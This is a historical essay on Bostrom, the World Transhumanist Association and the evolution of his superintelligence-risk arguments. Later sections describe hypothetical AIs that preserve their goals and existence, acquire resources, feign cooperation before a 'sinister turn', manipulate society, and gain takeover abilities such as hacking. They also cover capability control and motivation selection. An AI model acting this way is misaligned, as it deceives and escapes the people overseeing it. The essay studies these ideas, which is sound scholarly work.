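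In the same message he wrote that people should start doing transhumanism in a way that was "academically respectable". In 2005 Bostrom used the same phrase to explain why he and David Pearce had founded the WTA. He wrote that they had wanted an organisation open to all political views and a more mature transhumanism, freed from its reputation for "cultishness". The 1997 message shows that he already wanted academic respectability as a doctoral student, three months before he announced the WTA. He was therefore not just attributing the priorities he had in 2005, as an Oxford academic, to his younger self.

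### Were the Extropians libertarians?

On 30 October a Dutch subscriber asked the list for the main difference between extropy and transhumanism. Bostrom replied that extropianism also included the belief that something like anarcho-capitalism, a market society without a state, was good. Every Extropian was therefore a transhumanist, but not the other way round. He added that he was meeting Pearce that Sunday to plan a transhumanist association for Britain.

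Max More objected that his Extropian Principles defined an Extropian, and that they had never included libertarianism. Bostrom apologised the next day, called his own description confused and redefined extropianism as transhumanism plus the claim that More's Principles were right. He was still puzzled, because subscribers had scolded someone for debating "basics" on the list, and in practice this seemed to mean debating libertarianism. On 2 November More described an imaginary Extropian who was not a libertarian. She preferred free markets but supported taxes to pay for school vouchers and wanted governments to act together on global warming.

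Bostrom had also asked More whether someone could be an Extropian and still support a worldwide dictatorship, believing it was probably the only way to prevent a nanotechnological disaster that would end life on Earth. More said he could tell that Bostrom was a philosopher. He allowed that a person who really believed this might support the dictatorship temporarily while looking for a better solution, but under anything like normal assumptions his answer was no.

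The political difference mattered for the debate about risk because Extropians had to treat central control as a last resort, even against extinction, while other transhumanists could treat it as one option among several. Within a year or so Bostrom was arguing on the list that a singleton might prevent disastrous competition. But he never gave this as a reason for founding a separate organisation, and in 1997 he was asking only about definitions.

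More was right about the definition, since he had written it, but Bostrom's first answer fairly described many Extropians. In 1999 Bostrom quoted the Extropians' FAQ, which called them "close kin to the libertarians". That August a subscriber complained that some members had joined when the list had "an explicit anarcho-capitalist bias" and considered the recent changes a "wimp-out". Another subscriber, Dick Gray, had already written of his "surprise and chagrin" that More no longer defined Extropians as libertarian transhumanists. More (1998) replied that Extropians had to support an open society, whereas other transhumanists might want supposed experts to organise society and push it into the future.

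### What the founders announced

By 2 February 1998, the plan for a British association had become a plan for a world one. That day, Bostrom (1998) published the WTA's mission statement on the Extropians list in *Announcement*. The WTA had "the aim of turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". It would promote research and debate, and make the public more aware of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies involved. Membership was free. Bostrom was looking for people to run web pages and design a logo, and said he was quite excited.

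He did not mention cults. He was recruiting among the Extropians, and it would have been tactless to tell them that some people found their gatherings cultish. But their image was a real problem. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on Ben Goertzel's website, describes an exchange in which someone refuses to compare people at the bottom of society with failed reptilian strains, and Hans Moravec replies, "But I would." The essay says that, put this way, extropianism starts to seem like "a dangerous and weird fringe philosophy". A student who wanted a professor to supervise a thesis on superintelligence would have preferred not to be associated with it.

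Bostrom brought the WTA his position in a philosophy department and his contacts on the list, and he did much of the writing. Pearce brought a moral programme. He argued that people should use drugs, and later perhaps genetic engineering, to abolish suffering in humans and other animals, and should redesign their minds to run on "gradients of bliss" instead of pleasure and pain. Pearce also shared the organising. When Bostrom (1998), in *WTA mailing list*, opened a list for active volunteers on 27 February, people could join through either founder. Pearce's website also hosted Bostrom's homepage.

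Pearce's interests are easy to recognise in the introductory essay *What is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998), which lists lifelong emotional well-being immediately after superintelligent machines and mentions Pearce's "paradise-engineering". Pearce's programme had little to do with dangerous AI. Both founders believed that technology could transform the human condition, a view broad enough for them to care about very different parts of it.

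### The Declaration and the FAQ

The WTA's volunteers began by drafting a statement of belief. On 27 March Bostrom brought the draft to the Extropians list for comments (Bostrom 1998, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*). Tom Morrow, the co-founder of *Extropy*, replied that it was not really a set of principles and suggested calling it a declaration. Bostrom adopted the name and redrafted the last clause to state that most transhumanists believed in individual freedom and the free market, but that transhumanism was "in itself" politically neutral. On 8 April he announced the version that would "have to do for now" (Bostrom 1998, *Transhumanist Declaration*).

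Humanity+ credits *The Transhumanist Declaration* (1998) to 22 people, including Baily, Sandberg, More, Morrow and the artist Natasha Vita-More, who was on the Extropy Institute's advisory council. Leading Extropians therefore helped write a founding document of the broader WTA, which makes it hard to call the WTA a breakaway group. In the same year, More subtitled version 3.0 of his own Principles "A Transhumanist Declaration".

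The FAQ took longer to write. In July 1998 Bostrom posted 28 questions and objections and proposed discussing the answers seven at a time, with anyone free to comment (Bostrom 1998, *Let's work on the FAQ!*). More than fifty people commented. Anders Sandberg, Vita-More and Kathryn Aegis, a feminist and disability rights activist, supplied substantial parts of the text, and Bostrom put it together. On 20 February 1999 he presented the finished FAQ, which ran to more than 15,000 words (Bostrom 1999, *The FAQ is completed!*). He wrote that some objections rested on misunderstandings and deserved a vigorous reply, but that others pointed to genuine problems, which he did not want to escape through clever rhetoric.

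Vita-More congratulated him the same day but had two complaints. She was an Extropian but not a libertarian, and she did not want the FAQ to link the two. She also thought More deserved more credit for originally defining transhumanism, because Bostrom had attributed the definition to many people, "especially Kathryn Aegis and Max More". Bostrom explained that he had meant only the wording in the FAQ, and Vita-More accepted a sentence that made this clear. The next day Bostrom added that Julian Huxley had introduced the word for a different but related concept, and that many people had gradually shaped the modern one.

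### Members, conferences and a constitution

The founders were impatient for growth. "Transhumanism needs to become utterly mainstream," they wrote in *WTA Update 2*, an October newsletter that Bostrom and Pearce both signed (Bostrom 1998). They reported 275 members, up from 120 at the end of May. A Dutch group, Transcedo, had held the first TransVision conference, and the Swedish group Aleph would hold the next in Stockholm. Bostrom and Thom Quinn were preparing a reader of central transhumanist texts, preferably for a major university press. The founders urged members with academic jobs to talk to their colleagues, and suggested that just mentioning the word "transhumanism" often enough could probably do a lot of good.

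By this point Bostrom and Pearce were doing public relations as well as scholarship. Repeating a word in the coffee room may make it familiar, but it doesn't give people a reason to accept the ideas behind it.

The WTA had 466 members by February 1999 (Bostrom 1999, *WTA Update 3*), but it remained loose and informal until 2001. That year Bostrom met James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, and Mark Walker, a philosopher at the University of Toronto. The members elected Hughes secretary. The WTA then adopted a constitution, registered as a non-profit and built up local groups. By 2005 Bostrom counted about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. Volunteers ran all its activities.

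Hughes also brought a political position. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argued for "democratic transhumanism", in which governments would regulate new technologies for safety and make sure that everyone could benefit from them. The Extropy Institute criticised the label in its answer to the question of whether transhumanists shared political views, which More posted in June 2004. The institute said that socialist transhumanists sometimes called themselves democratic when they really meant to use government power to impose their idea of equality. It also objected to outsiders who treated all Extropians as having the same politics. The WTA was open to every political view, but Hughes, its most energetic organiser, was well to the left of most Extropians.

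### How the journal reviewed papers

The *Journal of Transhumanism* was the part of the WTA that most resembled an academic discipline. Bostrom was its first editor, and Robin Hanson succeeded him in October 1998, when the journal had published two papers. Hanson had written the second, on whether explosive economic growth was close.

In *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism*, a message to the Extropians list, Hanson (1998) explained that the journal used peer review and needed experts in many fields. He asked volunteers to send him a paragraph describing their expertise, with evidence such as degrees, publications or projects. The slowest evaluation so far had taken three weeks, which is faster than at most philosophy journals.

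When Walker took over in 2001, he promised in *Ruminations on the Journal of Transhumanism* (Walker 2001) to judge each paper by the standards of its own field, so a paper on law would have to meet the standards of law journals. Authors who met those standards could defend any position. He wanted the journal to reach university academics, scientists and technologists, and planned survey articles to show them that transhumanist questions bore on their own subjects. He suggested that even a student of medieval theology might have something to say about superintelligence, since theologians had long discussed the mind of God. He conceded that transhumanism was "not exactly academic mainstream at this point", three years after Bostrom had announced that goal.

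Blackford (2014), in *Transhumanism and The Journal of Evolution and Technology*, names Bostrom, Hanson, Walker and Hughes as the journal's editors before him. The Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History* (the journal has changed its name twice) leaves out Walker's first term. It also dates the name *Journal of Evolution and Technology* to November 2004, when the IEET took over from the WTA, but Bostrom was already using that name in October 2003. The journal puts its historical acceptance rate at roughly 20 per cent.

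Hanson was recruiting at least some of the journal's referees from the Extropians list, so its low acceptance rate does not show that they were independent of the movement. A referee found there might be an excellent economist, but was unlikely to reject a paper because the whole subject seemed absurd, which was the objection the students' professors had raised. So when the journal accepted Bostrom's paper on existential risks, published in 2002, this was reasonable evidence that the paper was competent, but much weaker evidence that academics outside the movement accepted its premises.

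Outsiders could easily miss the difference. Oxford's research archive correctly lists Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanism as a peer-reviewed journal article, but readers of the entry would not learn that he had co-founded the journal, the association that first published the journal and the institute that was publishing it by 2005.

### What did the WTA want academics to accept?

Bostrom and Pearce wanted academics to accept transhumanism as a whole. AI risk was a small part of transhumanism and hardly appeared in the early documents for outsiders. Bostrom's introductory essay of 1998, which survives in a slightly revised version, describes ten prospects. Superintelligent machines come first and the extinction of intelligent life comes seventh. The section on extinction discusses nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and terrorists with nanotechnology, but not AI, although Bostrom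 had warned the Extropians about malicious AI in 1996. Perhaps he thought nanotechnology was easier to explain, or more urgent. In a postscript of September 2001, he wrote that his first task had been to make people aware of the possibilities, and that he now paid more attention to obstacles and dangers.

It was also unclear whether transhumanism was a prediction or a set of values. In *Defining Transhumanism*, Hanson (1998) proposed that it was only the idea that new technologies would probably change the world so much within a century or two that our descendants would in many ways no longer be human. People could accept this idea and be horrified by it, and Hanson wondered why so few seemed to be. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, became a famous example in 2000 when he called for an end to research on the most dangerous technologies, yet he would count as a transhumanist under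 Hanson's definition.

Bostrom's one-sentence definition of April 1998 combined the prediction with the claim that overcoming biological limits by rational methods is good. This was awkward for someone who wanted to found an academic discipline, because disciplines do not usually require their members to agree on the answer beforehand. Bostrom (2003), in version 2.1 of the FAQ, separated the two by defining transhumanism both as a movement in favour of enhancing human beings and as the study of the "promises, and potential dangers" of the technologies. A scholar could take up the study, which clearly included AI risk, without joining the movement. He also described the WTA's purpose more modestly, as seeking academic acceptance for a philosophical and cultural movement, and no longer mentioned a new discipline.

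Bostrom had also discussed superintelligence in the first FAQ, and Billy Brown objected to his advice there to give it a moral code. By 2003 he had a full answer on extinction. He wrote that AI systems of the day and their near-term successors did not threaten human existence, but that a superintelligence with goals hostile or indifferent to human welfare could wipe humanity out. If it served only its programmers or one company, people might survive but permanently lose most of what humanity could have become. He thought it too optimistic to put the chance of an existential disaster from all causes below 20 per cent. Even so, he wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help people control nanotechnology but not the other way round. We can't assume he gave the same answer in 1999, since he had thoroughly revised the text and added a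 good deal of new material, with editorial help from Yudkowsky.

The Declaration changed too. The 1998 drafts describe artificial intellects as minds whose limits technology might remove and whose well-being matters, and they call for serious effort to understand the long-term consequences of technology. The version that the Humanity+ board adopted in March 2009 goes further and makes reducing existential risks an urgent priority that should be "heavily funded". Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk only in 2002, so the original drafters did not have it. But even the 2009 version does not name AI as a danger, and it mentions future artificial intellects only among the beings whose well-being transhumanists advocate.

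The WTA is therefore good evidence that Bostrom was trying to legitimize transhumanism five years before he reached Oxford, but saying that he founded it to legitimize the fear of AI would overstate the case.

### Who made transhumanism?

The Extropians have a strong claim to have created the movement that the WTA wanted to make respectable. Max More's essay *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013) calls his Principles, first published in 1990, the first fully developed transhumanist philosophy, and *Welcome to Max More*, on his website, credits him with founding the philosophy of transhumanism. Bostrom largely agreed about the definition, writing in 2005 that More had produced the first one in the modern sense. Bostrom was less generous in his answer to Vita-More.

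The two accounts differ more on the FAQ. Bostrom called it one of the WTA's two founding documents and said he had produced it with other people's help. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?* attributes it to the inspirational work of several transhumanists, naming Bostrom last of six, and dates the WTA's adoption of it to 2001. The messages of 1998 and 1999 support Bostrom's account, since he listed the questions, organised the discussion and presented the result. The founders also included the FAQ in the WTA's plans in October 1998, though formal adoption may well have had to wait until the association had a constitution.

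In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, Max More wrote that most of current transhumanism grew from the Extropians, and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were participants "among many others". He recalled that two graduate students with no money had built the Extropy Institute, long before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement. He counted Bitcoin and work on AI and neural networks among the Extropians' achievements. He did not mention warnings about AI, although he had raised the question of an AI's values on the Extropians' mailing list in August 1996. He was prouder of his Proactionary Principle, which he had devised to oppose the "disastrous" precautionary principle.

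## What did Bostrom's published papers add to his mailing-list arguments?

While arguing with the Extropians, Bostrom also wrote about superintelligence for philosophers and futurists. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) proposed "a new type of philosophy, a philosophy whose aim is prediction". He wrote the first version at the LSE in April 1997, seven months after his argument with Hanson, and last revised it in September 1998, before his quarrel with Yudkowsky that December.

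Bostrom thought that new technology was raising questions too broad for any one science, and that scholars were leaving them to politicians and the press. He gave three reasons why philosophers should take them on. Many new disciplines had developed within philosophy before becoming independent, philosophers' training in analysis would help with muddled questions, and how people answer some old philosophical problems will affect the future. For example, if people decide that a copy of a brain on a computer would not be the same person, few will upload themselves.

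The doomsday argument was another of his examples. Suppose one urn holds ten balls and another holds a million, each set numbered from 1, and nobody knows which urn is which. Someone draws ball number 7 from the left urn. If the odds were even beforehand, the chance that the left urn is the one with ten balls is now about 99.999 per cent. The argument applies the same reasoning to a person's place in the order of human births. Being roughly the sixty billionth human is much more likely if 100 billion people will ever live than if many trillions will. Bostrom had once thought he could explain what was wrong with this argument, but he was no longer certain.

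He also proposed a new discipline, "the philosophy of superintelligence". Its questions would be whether a superintelligence could outwit people who had taken strict precautions, and whether one superintelligence could control another. He had argued against Hanson on both, but here he left them open. He saw no reason to consider the subject less academically legitimate than aesthetics or political philosophy.

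In his worked example, which was about motivation, Bostrom imagined an "autopotent" system, one that understands its own design and can rewire itself as it likes. If its makers rewarded it with pleasure for solving a physics problem, it would realise that it could switch on the pleasure directly, and would then lose interest in physics. Bostrom proposed making the solution itself the final goal, because a system that wants the problem solved gains nothing by making itself believe that it has solved it. This was more careful than his 1996 posts, in which he simply assumed malice.

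In the same essay he doubted the popular idea that superintelligences would devote themselves to intellectual or spiritual pursuits, and he warned against assuming that human psychology would carry over to them. This is an early form of the orthogonality thesis, and he wrote it at least eleven weeks before he made the related point to Yudkowsky. So he did not always test his ideas on the Extropians before revising them for academics.

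### When might superintelligence arrive?

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He first estimated how much computing the human brain does. It has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses. If each synapse carries 100 signals a second and each signal contains 5 bits, the total is roughly 10^17 operations per second. He considered this an upper limit because the brain seems to duplicate much of its work. His lower estimate was Hans Moravec's figure of 10^14, which Moravec got by comparing the retina with robot vision programs that do a similar job and scaling up to the whole brain.

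The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Speed therefore had to double about six times to reach the lower estimate and about sixteen times to reach the upper one. Bostrom assumed that speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, so he calculated that computers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines.

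For the software, he suggested copying the basic principles of the brain. This would work only if genes didn't specify every mental function separately, and he had evidence that they don't. When researchers redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to visual features. The visual cortex also helps some people who went blind early in life to read Braille. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012. He expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI quickly, since AIs would help to design better AIs and could copy skills from one another.

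The hardware forecast did well. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, exceeding Moravec's estimate. His software forecast was less accurate. In 1998 he thought that backpropagation, which trains neural networks by passing errors backwards through them, worked poorly beyond a few thousand neurons, yet developers now use it to train the largest AI models. He also became less confident that superintelligence would arrive early. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* he put the chance of superintelligence within 40 years at more than half, but in a 2008 postscript he put the chance by 2033 at less than half. He explained there that by outlining "the case for" an early date he had not meant to deny that there was a case against it.

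*How Long Before Superintelligence?* contains very little about danger. Bostrom wrote that whether suitable programming could guarantee that superintelligences would never harm humans was a "contentious topic", and predicted that people would probably build them even without a guarantee. He did not explain why they might do harm, or repeat what he had told the Extropians two years earlier, that a single malicious AI could probably annihilate humanity.

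### From a nanotechnology meeting to the WTA's journal

Bostrom first presented his paper on existential risks at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler had co-founded to promote nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, on the institute's website, he described the written version as a "beefed-up" form of his talk to a small group there, asked for comments, and wondered whether it could become a Foresight white paper. On 12 May 2001, in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2001), he offered the Extropians list a "presentable version", with a spoiler warning for anyone planning to hear him give it again at the TransVision conference in Berlin. The WTA's *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in March 2002. All of these audiences were transhumanists or people with a strong interest in nanotechnology.

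In the journal's version of *Existential Risks*, Bostrom gave his address as the philosophy department at Yale. The copy on his website now has "Oxford University" under his name, though he did not move there until 2003. He wrote *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in London, and a version from December 1997 gives the LSE as his address, but the copy on his website gives Oxford. He may have just put his current employer on all his papers, and both website copies give the original dates. Even so, a reader could easily conclude that the concept of existential risk came from Oxford. Oxford's research archive, which added the paper in 2008, has a note that Bostrom was at Yale when it was published.

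Bostrom changed the abstract between the 2001 and 2002 versions. The first named only nanotechnology and machine intelligence as sources of danger, but the second put "well-known threats such as nuclear holocaust" before them. He may have wanted to begin with a danger that people outside the movement already feared. He also referred to the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines, instead of that of "human civilization".

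### What counts as an existential risk?

Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal, depending on whether people can recover from the harm). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

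Under this definition, humanity could survive and still suffer an existential disaster, or die out without one if the machines that replaced it realised the same potential. Bostrom had been open to the second possibility before. In 1996 he wondered whether people should let AIs annihilate them if this was for the best, and in a footnote to *Predictions from Philosophy?* he allowed that the replacement of humans by something superior might not count as doomsday.

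Bostrom argued that people can't manage existential risks by trial and error, because they would not survive the first error to learn from it. He also argued that markets will do too little to reduce these risks, since everyone benefits from the reduction whether or not they paid for it.

Bostrom then divided existential risks into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life dies out suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity is reached, but it covers only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything that people value.

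Three of these classes depend on the idea of posthumanity. Someone content for people to live much as they do now, healthy and at peace, for another million years might not see a crunch as a disaster. The basic definition does not mention posthumans, so one can accept the concept of existential risk without being a transhumanist. But the classification makes much more sense to someone who already thinks humanity ought to use its potential to become posthuman.

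Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, though he meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and just above an engineered virus. He gave AI only one short paragraph. In his example, programmers mistakenly make a subgoal the AI's highest goal. When they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

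By March 1999, Bostrom had already told the Extropians that an AI without malice might kill people just for their atoms. His published work added a general category that grouped a badly programmed AI with nuclear war and engineered viruses, and gave shared reasons for taking them all seriously.

### Paperclips and the cost of delay

In 2003 Bostrom published a six-page paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in a volume from a cybernetics institute. He warned that he had room only for a "cartoonish sketch". Some of the paper repeated what he had already told the Extropians. He had written in his FAQ entry of August 1998 that superintelligence would be the last invention humans ever needed to make, and in February 1999 that an AI would not want to change its fundamental values.

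However, Bostrom improved the argument about values. He compared the AI to a friend, and pointed out that someone trying to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend. He admitted that this reasoning might not apply to humans, who have competing drives and perhaps no top goal. It works for a mind with a clearly identified top goal, so he recommended building superintelligence that way. In 1999 he had told Yudkowsky that anything intelligent must have goals, but in the paper he treated a clear goal structure as something designers would have to choose.

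He also expanded his idea that the AI could help interpret its own instructions. In 1999 he had wanted it to follow its makers' intentions. He now suggested asking it to estimate how people would judge the possible outcomes if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think.

The paper's most famous example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom imagined that a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the AI's goals, and the AI turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He also worried that creators might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves, and about a false utopia that looks desirable now but lacks something essential.

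Bostrom nevertheless concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that they would probably have to take the gamble sooner or later. As in the FAQ of the same year, he also wanted superintelligence to come first so that it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology. The argument's weakness is that the danger from superintelligence may depend on how long people have had to prepare for it. An extra twenty years of research on AI motivation could be worth more than protection from nanotechnology. In writing "with great care", Bostrom conceded this point without indicating how much delay the care would justify.

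In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed in developing technology, because the probability that space will be colonised at all matters most. He held this even though every year of delay loses a great many lives that would have been worth living, since very advanced technology could allow the accessible universe to support an enormous number of happy people.

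If a space-faring civilisation could flourish for a billion years, it would lose 1 per cent of that time to a delay of ten million years. A one-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction would reduce its time by the same amount, on average. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years to avoid that extra risk. The argument is much weaker for anyone who cares only about people already alive, since they would all die during such a delay.

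When Bostrom told Yudkowsky in 1998 that a year's wait could be worthwhile, he was thinking of people then alive. By 2003 he had an argument for caution that depended mostly on people who did not yet exist. This argument is consistent with his advice to build superintelligence soon, because he wanted speed as a means to safety, but it means he would have to give up speed if it turned out to be dangerous.

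### What did his critics object to?

Bostrom wrote *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2003) for the journal *Futures* in 1999, and repeated much of the hardware argument in it. Five people commented on the paper in the journal, and Bostrom replied in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. He first summarised his claims, which were that there was a substantial probability that machines would outsmart humans within 50 years, that this would have immense consequences, and that people should therefore give it serious attention.

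Most of the objections differed from those on the Extropians list, where almost everybody assumed that superintelligence was possible. Jerry Ravetz thought that anyone who knew how often IT systems malfunction would soon give up "fantasies" about computers that keep getting smarter. Bostrom replied that an AI modelled on the brain could tolerate errors as brains do, unlike ordinary programs. Steve Fuller wanted reasons to think that superhuman computers would be available to ordinary middle-class people, because he believed that they, not elites, determine the course of history. Bostrom answered that a few AIs could change the world through their inventions, and that copies would be cheap. He conceded to Ellen Jenkins that the word "outsmart" in his title suggested machines plotting against humans.

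When Rakesh Kapoor brought up Bostrom's participation in the transhumanist movement, Bostrom described transhumanism as an attempt to steer technology towards broad human benefit. He said he was involved in the movement, and had written the article, because he was concerned about where AI might lead.

In print, Bostrom was much more guarded about the dangers of machine intelligence than he had been on the mailing list. He wrote that it was "very far from obvious" that machine intelligence would increase overall risk, since it could also reduce other risks, and that the question was beyond the scope of his article. Perhaps he thought he should first address readers who doubted that such machines were possible.

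### The orthogonality thesis in 1998, 2003 and 2012

The orthogonality thesis is the clearest example of how Bostrom's papers developed an idea from his mailing-list posts. In the message that Yudkowsky quoted in December 1998, Bostrom doubted that being superintelligent implied being moral. He made a broader claim in 2003 in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named and defended the thesis that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. He called the two "orthogonal" because they can be drawn as perpendicular axes on a graph where almost every point represents a possible mind.

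| | Post, 1998 | *Ethical Issues*, 2003 | *The Superintelligent Will*, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A superintelligence need not be moral | Its motives need not be humanlike | Almost any intelligence can go with almost any final goal |
| Examples | Very intelligent, wicked humans | An AI that wants only paperclips | AIs that want to count sand grains, calculate pi or make paperclips |
| Would it know what is right? | It should, if it is intelligent enough | Better than humans, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning | Possibly not |
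| Main support | Seeing what is good differs from wanting to do it | Arbitrary goals seem "perfectly possible" | Hume's theory, three defences without it, and a narrow definition of intelligence |
| Proposed remedy | Strong moral drives | A friendly top goal | No detailed remedy |

All three texts separate intelligence from motivation in the same way. The 2003 paper replaced the wicked human, whose desires are recognisably human, with a paperclip maker, whose only goal is one no human has ever had. This was an important change, but Bostrom gave hardly any argument that a mind with such a goal was possible.

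In 2012, Bostrom added an argument that began with David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every moral truth without acquiring a motive to act on it.

He then argued that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. First, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. Second, an agent might be highly intelligent without holding them. Third, someone might build a powerful system so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs or desires. A philosopher who thinks that moral judgement always brings some motivation could have objected to the 1998 post on that ground, but now has to answer all three arguments.

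Bostrom also separated intelligence from rationality, using an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be excellent at predicting, planning and finding means to his ends, which was all Bostrom meant by "intelligence". He argued similarly that even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

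In 1998 Bostrom was willing to agree that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise good and bad, but by 2012 he allowed that it might not. His earlier two-step remedy survives this change. It relied on the superintelligence to work out what people meant by words like "good", and predicting how humans use a word is a task for intelligence even in his narrow sense. The hard part is still giving the machine the goal of following that meaning.

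The later paper also undermines his earlier evidence from wicked geniuses. He wrote in 2012 that all human minds form a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, where the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours.

Bostrom arguably made the thesis easy to defend by defining intelligence as skill in pursuing goals, whatever they are, since it is then hard to see how more intelligence could rule out a goal. He defended the definition on the grounds that this skill is what matters for predicting what a machine will do, and that a machine lacking some finer sort of reason can still be very powerful. That seems logically right to me, but it leaves the thesis as a claim about what is possible. In a footnote, Bostrom himself distinguished the logical possibility of combining a level of intelligence with a goal from the practical ease of building such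 a machine. The thesis does not give the probability that a real developer will end up with a machine that has a dangerous goal.

### Why would a harmless goal be dangerous?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom added the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. The thesis was a reason to think that even a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi might not be harmless. He discussed five of these intermediate goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He credited the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro, who had published on the subject in 2008.

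Several parts of Bostrom's 2012 argument had appeared in his earlier writing. He had described self-improvement to the Extropians in 1996, and the preservation of goals and the usefulness of human atoms in 1999. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* he was trying to explain why nobody had seen any aliens, and he argued that a civilisation could have more of whatever it valued if it colonised space. In 2012 he applied almost the same reasoning to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Once it could build a self-copying probe, a single launch could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe, so even slightly useful resources would be worth collecting.

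Bostrom argued that giving an AI a modest goal might not limit its use of resources. An AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then keep using more resources to recheck the count. Each check would be worth less than the last, but if using resources had no downside for the AI and it had no better use for them, it would never have a reason to stop.

The paper was more careful than the posts about whether an agent would keep its goals. In 1999 Bostrom had allowed only one special case in which someone might rationally change a fundamental value, but in 2012 he listed several reasons to do so. An agent might change its goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or because others had preferences about what its goals should be. It might want to become more compassionate, or it might discard part of a complicated goal to save storage space. He also gave the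 example of people who don't particularly like children but decide to have one because they expect to love it when it arrives.

He ended with a warning about AIs that cooperate because cooperation is useful to them. An AI that calculates pi might serve humans well for years, but once it expected to calculate more digits by destroying them, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". The malicious AI he described in 1996 had appeared decent while it manipulated society. In the later argument, the AI need not be malicious, and its good behaviour may be sincere in that it serves the AI's goal for the moment.

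### What was new in *Superintelligence*?

Most of the premises of *Superintelligence* were already in print when the book came out in 2014. Bostrom combined them into one long argument and examined in much more depth how a superintelligent machine might arise, what it could do and how people might control it.

In 1996 Bostrom had mostly imagined an AI that took over through subtle suggestions. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, lists six abilities from his book that could help an AI take control: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Bostrom called these "superpowers" only if the AI was substantially better at them than the rest of the world put together. This demanding condition makes clearer what Hanson would have to deny. He had expected other AIs to keep up, in which case no single AI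 would have a superpower in this sense.

Bostrom had also discussed control on the list before he wrote *Superintelligence*. In December 1998, the day after he mentioned his planned paper on control to Yudkowsky, he told another subscriber that the trick was to choose an AI's values wisely instead of using coercion: "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police." In the book he developed this contrast into two kinds of methods. Capability control limits what an AI can do, for instance by confining it, and motivation selection shapes its goals. He examined particular methods of each kind and looked for ways they could fail, which he had never done at length in his posts.

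He had not left transhumanism behind either. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, his article for a general audience in The Conversation that September, describes the most attractive route to machine superintelligence as an indirect one, in which people first improve their institutions and their own minds, perhaps through genetic engineering. These improvements would not let people keep up with the machines, and would even make the machines arrive sooner, but the people in charge by then would be more competent. Many Extropians of the 1990s would have liked this idea.

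### Which papers did philosophy journals publish?

Bostrom's work on AI and existential risk appeared in several kinds of outlet, and only some of them were philosophical.

| Work | Outlet | Kind of outlet |
|---|---|---|
| *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) | *International Journal of Futures Studies* | Futures studies; a philosophy journal reprinted it in 2006 |
| *Existential Risks* (2002) | *Journal of Evolution and Technology* | Transhumanist |
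| *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) | Volume from a cybernetics institute | Systems research |
| *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2003) | *Futures* | Futures studies |
| *Astronomical Waste* (2003) | *Utilitas* | Philosophy |
| *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) | *Minds and Machines* | Philosophy and AI |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Oxford University Press | Academic book |

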